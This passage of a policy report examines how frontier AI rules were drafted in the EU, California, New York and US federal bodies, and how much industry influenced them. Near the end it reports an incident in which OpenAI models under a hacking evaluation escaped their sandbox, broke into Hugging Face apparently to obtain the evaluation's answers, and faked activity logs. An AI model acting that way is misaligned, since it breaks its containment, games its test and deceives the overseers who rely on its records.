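Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and the Office received about 430 submissions on its initial questions. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. Participants could comment on each draft in online meetings or in writing, usually within two weeks. For the third draft, the last one open to comment, they had until 30 March. The final code came out on 10 July, about two months late, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

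Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs in every drafting round because, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the code was mainly addressed to them. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The other participants in the drafting received only high-level minutes.

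Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, objected in *Bias baked in* (2025) that nobody else attended the companies' closed meetings. Competitors attended together, so the usual defence that companies won't discuss sensitive details in front of each other doesn't apply. A better defence is that a small meeting lets a chair ask an engineer follow-up questions, which a comment form does not. That would justify a separate meeting with the labs, but it would equally justify one with human rights lawyers or biosecurity specialists.

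### Two risks through the drafts

When the European Commission published the third draft, it explained that the chairs wanted clear commitments with room to adapt as the technology changed. They struck that balance differently for different risks. The first draft listed both loss of control over a model and large-scale illegal discrimination as systemic risks that every developer had to recognise, but only loss of control kept that status.

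| | First draft (November 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Compulsory, with a one-line definition | Compulsory | Compulsory, with a much fuller definition |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | On a list of other risks for "potential consideration" | Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights, but each decides whether its model poses a systemic one |

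The first draft described loss of control only as an inability to control powerful autonomous models. The final code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists several ways this could happen, including deception and evasion of human oversight. Developers therefore have much more to test for, but each company still writes its own criteria for how much of this risk is acceptable.

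The first draft listed the use of AI to automate AI research as a systemic risk of its own, but the final code lists it only as one of the ways in which people might lose control. Anthropic's chief executive now wants a legal speed limit on such automation, so the early drafters seem to have been right to list it separately.

The change on discrimination matters more. Suppose thousands of employers use software built on one model, and the model marks down job applications from women. The first draft required the model's developer to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk and assess it, and the third made this optional. The final code falls between the two. The developer must consider the possibility, but the detailed duties to test for the risk and reduce it don't apply if the developer concludes that the risk from its model isn't systemic.

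There is a respectable legal argument for the change. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even old, simple models can discriminate. The Act also covers biased hiring software separately, under its duties for "high-risk" systems. Unfortunately, the EU later postponed those duties.

### Did industry dilute the code?

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in April 2025 that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission objecting to the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes a private meeting between Google and the Commission in January 2025.

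Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious complaint about procedure in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote in June that the Commission had given privileged access to a few leading American companies that wanted a weaker code. The ordinary participants had sent their last comments in March, so they could not respond to what these companies said.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes a later and broader accusation, that the code "was diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights became optional. This fairly describes what happened to discrimination up to the third draft. But the paper relies on an article published in March 2025, before the final text restored part of the protection, and the provision on loss of control did not weaken in this way.

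Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that industry caused the shift. Google met the Commission in January, and assessing the risk of discrimination was optional by March. The timing suggests industry influence, but the chairs might have accepted the legal argument on their own, or the companies might have persuaded them by arguing it well. Only the chairs' working drafts and a full record of the meetings could settle the question.

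Other critics thought the drafts were too strict. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry site, complained that the drafters had gone off track early and ignored terms agreed in the Act. An article in Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, also argued that the third draft introduced new requirements instead of clarifying existing ones. If that is right, some of the later cuts only returned the code to what legislators had agreed. As in the licence example, whether those cuts count as dilution depends on whether the code is compared with the earlier drafts or with the Act.

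Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) defends the code as valuable for global governance but acknowledges that the speed of the drafting and the technical language kept some groups from taking part. The best evidence for the defence is probably that the code, unlike the White House accord, requires a company to hold back a model if the company has not found its risk acceptable. The experts also finished in about ten months, and most of the leading labs accepted the result.

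### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

By April 2026, 28 organisations had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. None of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, was on the list.

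Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, cited "legal uncertainties" and said that the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. A company has reason to say this about any rule it dislikes, but the refusal is some evidence that industry did not get everything it wanted. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it loses the simpler route to showing compliance and has to persuade the Commission by other means.

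The Act's duties for these developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Commission says its AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers during that year to improve how they assessed and reduced systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers, demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, and order a company to correct problems, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

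The Commission began cautiously. An official said that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. This is sensible for a new regulator, because a company that fixes a fault quickly protects people better than one that is fined after years in court. The approach is also hard for outsiders to judge, because they can't easily tell a developer that has quietly fixed a problem from one that the Office has let off.

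The experts could not close the gap on unreleased models, because a code of practice cannot extend the law it is based on. The AI Act excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. A lab might argue that this exclusion covers a model like Anthropic's Model 2.

### The standards committee

The EU chose different drafters for the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, schools, courts and critical infrastructure. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC), to write technical standards. Once the Commission has approved one of these harmonised standards and published a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Companies may comply in other ways, but following the standard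 is usually easiest.

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. They do not publish its members' names, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society.

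The group acknowledges that the sample leaves out some of the committee's more than 200 experts. It saw no reason to suspect bias, but consultants probably have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn.

The official figures seem to conflict with these. In February 2026, the European Commission replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The reply cited a survey of the committee in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But a year earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still had a majority.

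The two counts may differ because they classified consultants differently. If the survey counted consultants as independents, only the 54 company employees in the campaigners' sample (38%) would count as industry, and both counts could describe much the same committee. Which count is more informative depends on who pays the consultants, which they don't have to disclose publicly.

Headcounts also don't show how the committee works. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries express very similar opinions: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position its members agreed on. An official on one national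 committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work there and at most five wrote the standards.

The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they can't vote. ETUC, the trade union confederation, receives about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, roughly the salary Karpf saw Anthropic offer for one entry-level job. These groups still have some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group.

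### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission wanted the standards finished in 2025. By February 2026 it had not approved any, and it told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay. One cause was a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for how organisations manage AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that large American companies pushed to use it for the AI Act's quality management requirement. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard was also the editor of the European one.

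The proposal's advantage was that many companies could have used one standard worldwide. But the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said the international standard dealt with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. "Risk" in the Act also means danger to people's health, safety and rights, whereas in the international standard it means risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people against its own opportunities and profits.

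The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and the committee agreed to go through it line by line and keep only the parts that fitted. The argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

Some of the group's interviewees suspected that large companies deliberately delayed the work to keep it at the international level, where they have more influence. They offered no proof, and the delays had plenty of innocent causes. The Commission had requested the standards before legislators finished the Act, and had to issue a revised request in 2025. Its staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The committee's task was also new. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire, and nobody had written one to protect people from discrimination.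 Engineers can agree on a flammability test much more easily than on how much bias is acceptable. By late 2025 the committee had set strict time limits for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The amendment took effect days before the original deadline.

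The missing standards were the main official reason for the delay, and a good one. Without standards, a small company that sells hiring software would have had to guess what "appropriate" data or oversight meant, and pay lawyers to help. But many large companies wanted a delay anyway, and Birhane and colleagues accuse the Commission of uncritically adopting industry's call to "simplify" the Act. The Commission also had alternatives to a delay. It could have issued guidance to fill the gaps or written its own "common specifications", but in February it said it was not planning to write any such specifications.

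Making legal duties wait for standards creates a bad incentive, because a company that dislikes the duties and sits on the standards committee gains from every month of argument, even if it didn't start the argument. The duties for general-purpose models did not have to wait for standards, and developers of those models had a finished code when the law began to apply in August 2025.

### How expert, and how independent?

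Judging by their biographies, the code's chairs knew a great deal about machine learning, AI policy and copyright. The biographies mention no background in biosecurity or in running safety programmes in aviation or nuclear power, although the chairs could ask people with that experience for advice. Verfassungsblog's critic complained that standards specialists, the European Parliament and national governments had no meaningful part in the work. That seems too strong for the Parliament and national governments, since national representatives followed the drafting through their board and the Parliament invited the chairs to a meeting in December 2024.

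The way the AI Office assigned its experts may have mattered as much as which ones it chose. Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor who studies technology and human rights, was a vice-chair for copyright. The group that assessed systemic risks did have some expertise in discrimination, because its vice-chair Marta Ziosi had researched algorithmic bias. But several of the chairs were best known for work on the dangers of advanced AI. Bengio and his vice-chair Daniel Privitera, for example, had worked on an international scientific report about those dangers. Experts have their own priorities, so a group like this might have kept loss of control and demoted discrimination even without lobbying from companies.

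The rule against financial interests was stricter than anything the standards committee applies, but the AI Office did not specify whether a company's gift to a chair's university counted as an indirect interest. Birhane and colleagues describe how AI companies fund universities through joint posts, doctoral programmes and conference sponsorship. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint in *Bias baked in* was about the labs' access to the chairs, not the chairs' own finances, and Verfassungsblog's critic expressly did not question the chairs' expertise or openness. Publishing the chairs' declarations in full would have been an easy way to settle the matter. Unpaid work on this scale also favours people whose employers can spare them, and those employers may themselves receive donations.

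When participants disagreed, the chairs decided. They were supposed to look for common ground and reflect the submissions "as far as possible", but the AI Office's procedure included no vote. This was quick, and no single company could hold up the text for a year. But those who lost an argument, such as the groups that wanted the assessment of discrimination risks to stay compulsory, had no formal way to appeal. On the standards committee, members have to reach a consensus and national bodies then vote, which protects a minority better but favours whoever has the resources to keep arguing.

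Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to hold the standards committee to rules on conflicts of interest, balance and openness like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission refused, arguing that a conflict-of-interest rule would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of technical knowledge it badly needed. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

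The code of practice is a good answer to the Commission's argument. Its chairs could have no financial interest in the outcome, yet they heard from the labs in every round. The same arrangement would be harder for JTC 21, which has dozens of documents to write for many industries. It would need far more people than the code's thirteen volunteers, and would probably have to pay them.

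## Can governments write technical AI rules themselves?

The European Commission kept the power to write detailed rules itself in case the experts' code turned out badly. It hasn't used that power, and American governments have also left most of the technical detail to others. That may be wise, because few public bodies have the staff for the job. But unlike labs and independent experts, governments answer to voters and courts.

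### Answering to voters

Every safety rule leaves some risk, and whoever writes it decides that other people should bear that risk. Voters can remove legislators who decide badly, and courts can strike down agency rules that exceed the agency's statutory powers. The public doesn't elect a lab's chief executive and had no say in who chaired the EU's working groups.

In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for AI's benefits. Altman isn't obviously wrong, since aviation regulators also accept some risk of crashes. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

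Polls suggest that the public wants more regulation than it has. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

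The last result is probably the most useful because the question included a cost. But an "independent" standard could come from an agency, a panel of experts or a private body, so the answer is better evidence against self-regulation than for government-written rules.

Elected governments can also ignore what voters want. According to Austin, before the White House accord President Trump threatened the labs with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. Voters can vote against his party over this, but AI is one of many issues in an election.

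### Money and staff

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts CAISI, which relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, with American car regulators, who run crash tests, publish the results and set safety standards. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. That would pay for 25 people at the $400,000 salary Karpf saw Anthropic offer for entry-level jobs, with nothing left for computers. Lower government salaries let CAISI afford more staff but make hiring harder.

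CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of its parent institute has filled in since. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

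Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. (The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

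Congress has been slow to help CAISI. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law and authorise $20 million a year for it, about a quarter of its British counterpart's budget. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

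The British institute shows that a government can build technical skill, since its own tests found the 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. But Britain set it up to do research and testing, not to regulate. The EU's AI Office has the legal power that both lack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, though that helps only if its staff know what to look for.

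American states have barely begun hiring staff to oversee AI. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists" (Hirst and Hossain, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). Lorica expects agencies to struggle to find enough people who understand frontier systems.

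A small agency could still write a few rules well, particularly if it borrowed specialists, but it could not easily design tests for biology, hacking and loss-of-control risks and then revise them every few months.

### California's first attempt

In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have had public officials write some of the technical rules. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took at least 10^26 operations to train. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, help set audit standards and issue regulations updating which models the law covered.

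Developers would still have written their own safety protocols, but within firmer limits than they face now. They would have had to hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down completely, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

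OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

He argued in his veto message that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so a law about the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

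The first reason is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law uses the same computing threshold and places its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This suggests he objected less to which models SB 1047 covered than to what it required of their developers.

### From the experts' report to the law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a new approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June and summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

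In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 to draw on the group's recommendations, as Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced. Legislators then narrowed it in early September, shortly before the final vote. The California Assembly analysis compares the bill with the report and lists the cuts:

| What the experts emphasised | What SB 53 requires | What legislators cut |
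|---|---|---|
| Openness about risks and safeguards | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Fuller reports from smaller developers |
| Oversight of models used internally | Large developers send the state regular risk summaries | Public disclosure of these assessments |
| Compulsory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers report within 15 days; the public may also report | Some kinds of incident that cause no harm |
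| Independent evaluation | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Compulsory audits from 2030 |
| Ways to update who is covered | A state department advises the legislature every year | The attorney general's power to update this by regulation |

All five ideas reached the law in some form, but the last two, which would have given real power to somebody other than the developer or the legislature, were weakened the most. By removing the attorney general's power, legislators gave up a faster way to adapt the law and added to the slowness that governments are often criticized for when regulating AI. The state department makes its first recommendations by January 2027, and any change then needs a new bill.

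The industry was divided over the bill. Anthropic supported it, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it. Legislators made the cuts to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also links them to industry lobbying.

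Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum penalty of 3% would be $15 million.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. The report's advisory group included Dean Ball, who is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, one of its writers, joined the California agency that receives the labs' incident reports. These moves show how few specialists there are and how strongly the labs can attract them, though they don't show that anyone slanted their advice.

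### Companies write, the state enforces

Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's reliance on company frameworks by arguing that legislators may lock in bad rules if they write detailed ones too early, but may act too late if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and requires them to produce evidence for later laws.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that governments should start by requiring transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment.

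The law requires a company to follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't. But the company may change the framework, even to make it more lenient, without penalty as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes much the same approach. Before the governor signed it, MultiState (2025) noted that she could bring it closer to SB 53 by requesting amendments. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and register with the state by 1 January 2027. They must report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

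The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law trusts companies to comply without providing a systematic way to check that they do. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

States have begun to fill this gap. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law that will require frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and that California is about to start approving and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks.

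### The first serious test

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and faced its first serious test that summer. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in an internal service and used it to reach the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. About 700 AI agents joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

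SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only on the scale of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

A developer may have to report a model that deceives it, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The evaluator METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not faked logs, so there was perhaps an argument for reporting the incident, but the state did not take that view.

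An earlier draft of the law might have covered the hack, because the September 2025 amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Legislators' poor understanding of the technology may therefore not explain the gap. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack too, though he was running for Congress when he said so and nobody can test the claim. Still, the bill's annual audits would have given an outsider a chance to spot the weak containment beforehand.

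It is also unclear how well companies are following the parts of SB 53 that do apply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53.

The state could also act through Attorney General Rob Bonta, who opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can cover more than the outside investigation OpenAI had allowed. In that investigation, METR and its partner Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

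California Attorney General Bonta announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that he had sued OpenAI on 15 November. The complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and, for weeks, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If the court agrees, it could order OpenAI to change its practices. A judge would then decide what counts as adequate containment, but only for one company and after the damage had occurred.

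New York has not yet enforced its law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general announced an AI unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Who overrides whom

These state laws may not last. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override state laws by itself, so blocking them still depends on Congress or the courts.

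The main proposal now is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan that has not been formally introduced. For three years it would override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It would also write CAISI into law and add federal provisions on frontier safety.

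Supporters of preemption argue that differing state laws are costly to follow. That is a good argument when the laws conflict, but the frontier safety laws mostly don't. A lab could handle the differences described here by reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor, which a company with $500 million in revenue can afford. SB 53 also overrides California's local rules on frontier models and lets the state accept federal rules that are at least as strict.

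Three years is also a long time in AI. The gap in SB 53's reporting rule came to light about seven months after the law took effect. If a federal law had a similar gap, states could not close it themselves and would have to wait for Congress. But a state cannot easily judge threats that depend on classified intelligence, and people in the other 49 states have no vote in California.

### Old powers and informal orders

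Without a frontier AI law, federal officials have used powers that Congress created for other purposes. In 2026 the FTC used its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices to investigate AI companies. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the federal and Californian inquiries as part of growing pressure on the labs.

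In a deception case, the FTC compares what a company told people with what it did. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury. These tests work better for a chatbot that misleads its users than for a model that a lab has never sold.

The FTC can still write detailed rules through settlements. In data security cases, it has often required a company to run a security programme and hire outside assessors for up to 20 years. It could impose similar terms on an AI lab, but they would bind only that lab.

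The investigation may also have been politically directed. Austin notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the White House accord, revealed the investigation the next morning, and joined the president's AI task force days later. One FTC official said that "we need to win this SI race absolutely". In Austin's view, the administration can approve the cooperation between labs that it likes and threaten antitrust action against cooperation that would slow them down. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and the FTC had opened the investigation weeks before the accord, so the signing can't have prompted it.

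The White House has also acted more directly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to issue the order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models. That month the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

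So governments can move fast when they want to. But because officials settled both cases informally, other labs could learn little about what would make a model safe enough, and the public had no draft rule to comment on. Although an elected president was in charge, the process lacked most of the checks that make government rules legitimate.

### A new agency?

Ramzanali and Lenhart proposed a more lasting solution on 2 December 2026. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft. They argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching old laws to cover new technologies, as programmers build up debt when they patch bad code instead of rewriting it. AI companies rely on cloud computing, search engines, app stores and personal data, which Congress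 never properly regulated either.

Several AI leaders prefer a private body modelled on FINRA. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in the summer of 2026, and Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella praised the idea. Austin says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already building one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the labs would fund and which would coordinate testing and incident reports. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under the SEC's supervision. They also cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that supervision.

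A single agency could judge safety and competition together. If labs asked to slow down jointly, its staff could weigh the extra time for safety work against the harm to customers and smaller rivals. Congress could also let the agency pay more than normal government salaries, as it does for the SEC, which would narrow the pay gap with the labs but not close it.

The plan's breadth is also its main political weakness. A narrow safety law would mostly affect a few frontier labs, but new rules on data and competition would give many other technology companies a reason to fight the bill. Congress is also unlikely to build a much larger agency quickly, since it has not yet settled on a budget for CAISI.

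Expertise would not protect a new agency from political pressure either. CAISI lost two directors in four months and stopped publishing its findings without any change in the law. Congress could make it harder for the new agency to stop publishing by requiring it by statute to publish test results.

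## How strong is the evidence that industry has captured frontier AI policy?

A president can pressure an agency like CAISI, and so can the companies it tests. Many critics believe those companies have already captured AI policy. To judge whether they are right, it helps to distinguish access, influence and capture. A company has access if officials listen to it. It has influence if they change a rule or a decision because of what it said or did. It has captured the policy only if the change also goes against the public interest.

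### What policy experts thought in 2024

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach employees of companies that develop general-purpose models, which avoided an obvious source of bias but left out the people who know best what the companies were trying to do.

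The researchers showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy (such as private meetings and dinners) in 13, influence over academics in 10, and withholding or selectively releasing information in nine. Only four named donations, and one named the flood of information that worried Wagner.

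As an example of agenda-setting, a former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else and usually beat officials who follow them. A think-tank executive worried that voluntary company frameworks would set the agenda for regulation. That was a good prediction, because California and New York now require large developers to publish such frameworks. These laws are evidence of industry influence, though a legislature might also copy a company's idea because it is sensible.

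Most interviewees feared weak or absent rules more than rules that shut out rivals. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One economist thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a newcomer would already need a billion dollars to train a model.

Most of the experts interviewed did not think that industry had already captured American policy. Wei and colleagues warn that it is too early to conclude that it had, because the debates are still going on. But in early 2024 the United States had hardly any rules for frontier AI, so there was little to capture. The sample was also small and not random, and the experts chose mechanisms from a list, which may have reminded them of some they would not have raised themselves. The interviews are good evidence of how companies seek influence, but weak evidence of how often they succeed.

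### Counting tactics in the news

To try to measure industry capture, Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms", from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim". Two researchers independently read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. After settling their disagreements, the team counted 249 instances and found at least one in 89 of the articles.

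This total is large, but it depends heavily on how the team chose the articles. The team drew 25 at random from 100 that its own experts had collected while discussing regulatory capture. Unsurprisingly, all 25 contained examples of it. The other 75 were Reuters articles about AI regulation, published around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

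Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. AI companies lobby constantly, but Reuters presumably doesn't report most of it because it is routine, so the 3% figure doesn't show that lobbying is rare. A count of news articles measures what reporters chose to write about. To estimate how common capture is, researchers would need a sample of policy decisions, including unreported ones and ones that industry lost.

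The list also includes behaviour that is not capture under the usual definitions. One of the most common mechanisms was disregard for existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. A company that breaks a law has not captured the people who wrote it, although it may be counting on weak enforcement. A chief executive's public complaint about unfair rules counts as "playing victim" even if it changes nothing.

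The labels were hard to apply. Before discussing their choices, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some but not all of the same mechanisms in 44, and none of the same mechanisms in 35. Discussing their differences probably improved the final labels, but another pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation, though they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their list is more useful for showing investigators where to look. For example, the articles described ten cases of people moving between government and industry, and in four of them an official held a stake in a company while in office.

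### What companies tell federal agencies

When an American federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send it written comments. Wagner had this channel in mind when she described information capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such capture in AI policy. They gathered the comments on 40 federal dockets (the public files for each proposal or request) from ten agencies. After excluding mass mailings and anything shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 comments, and they used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

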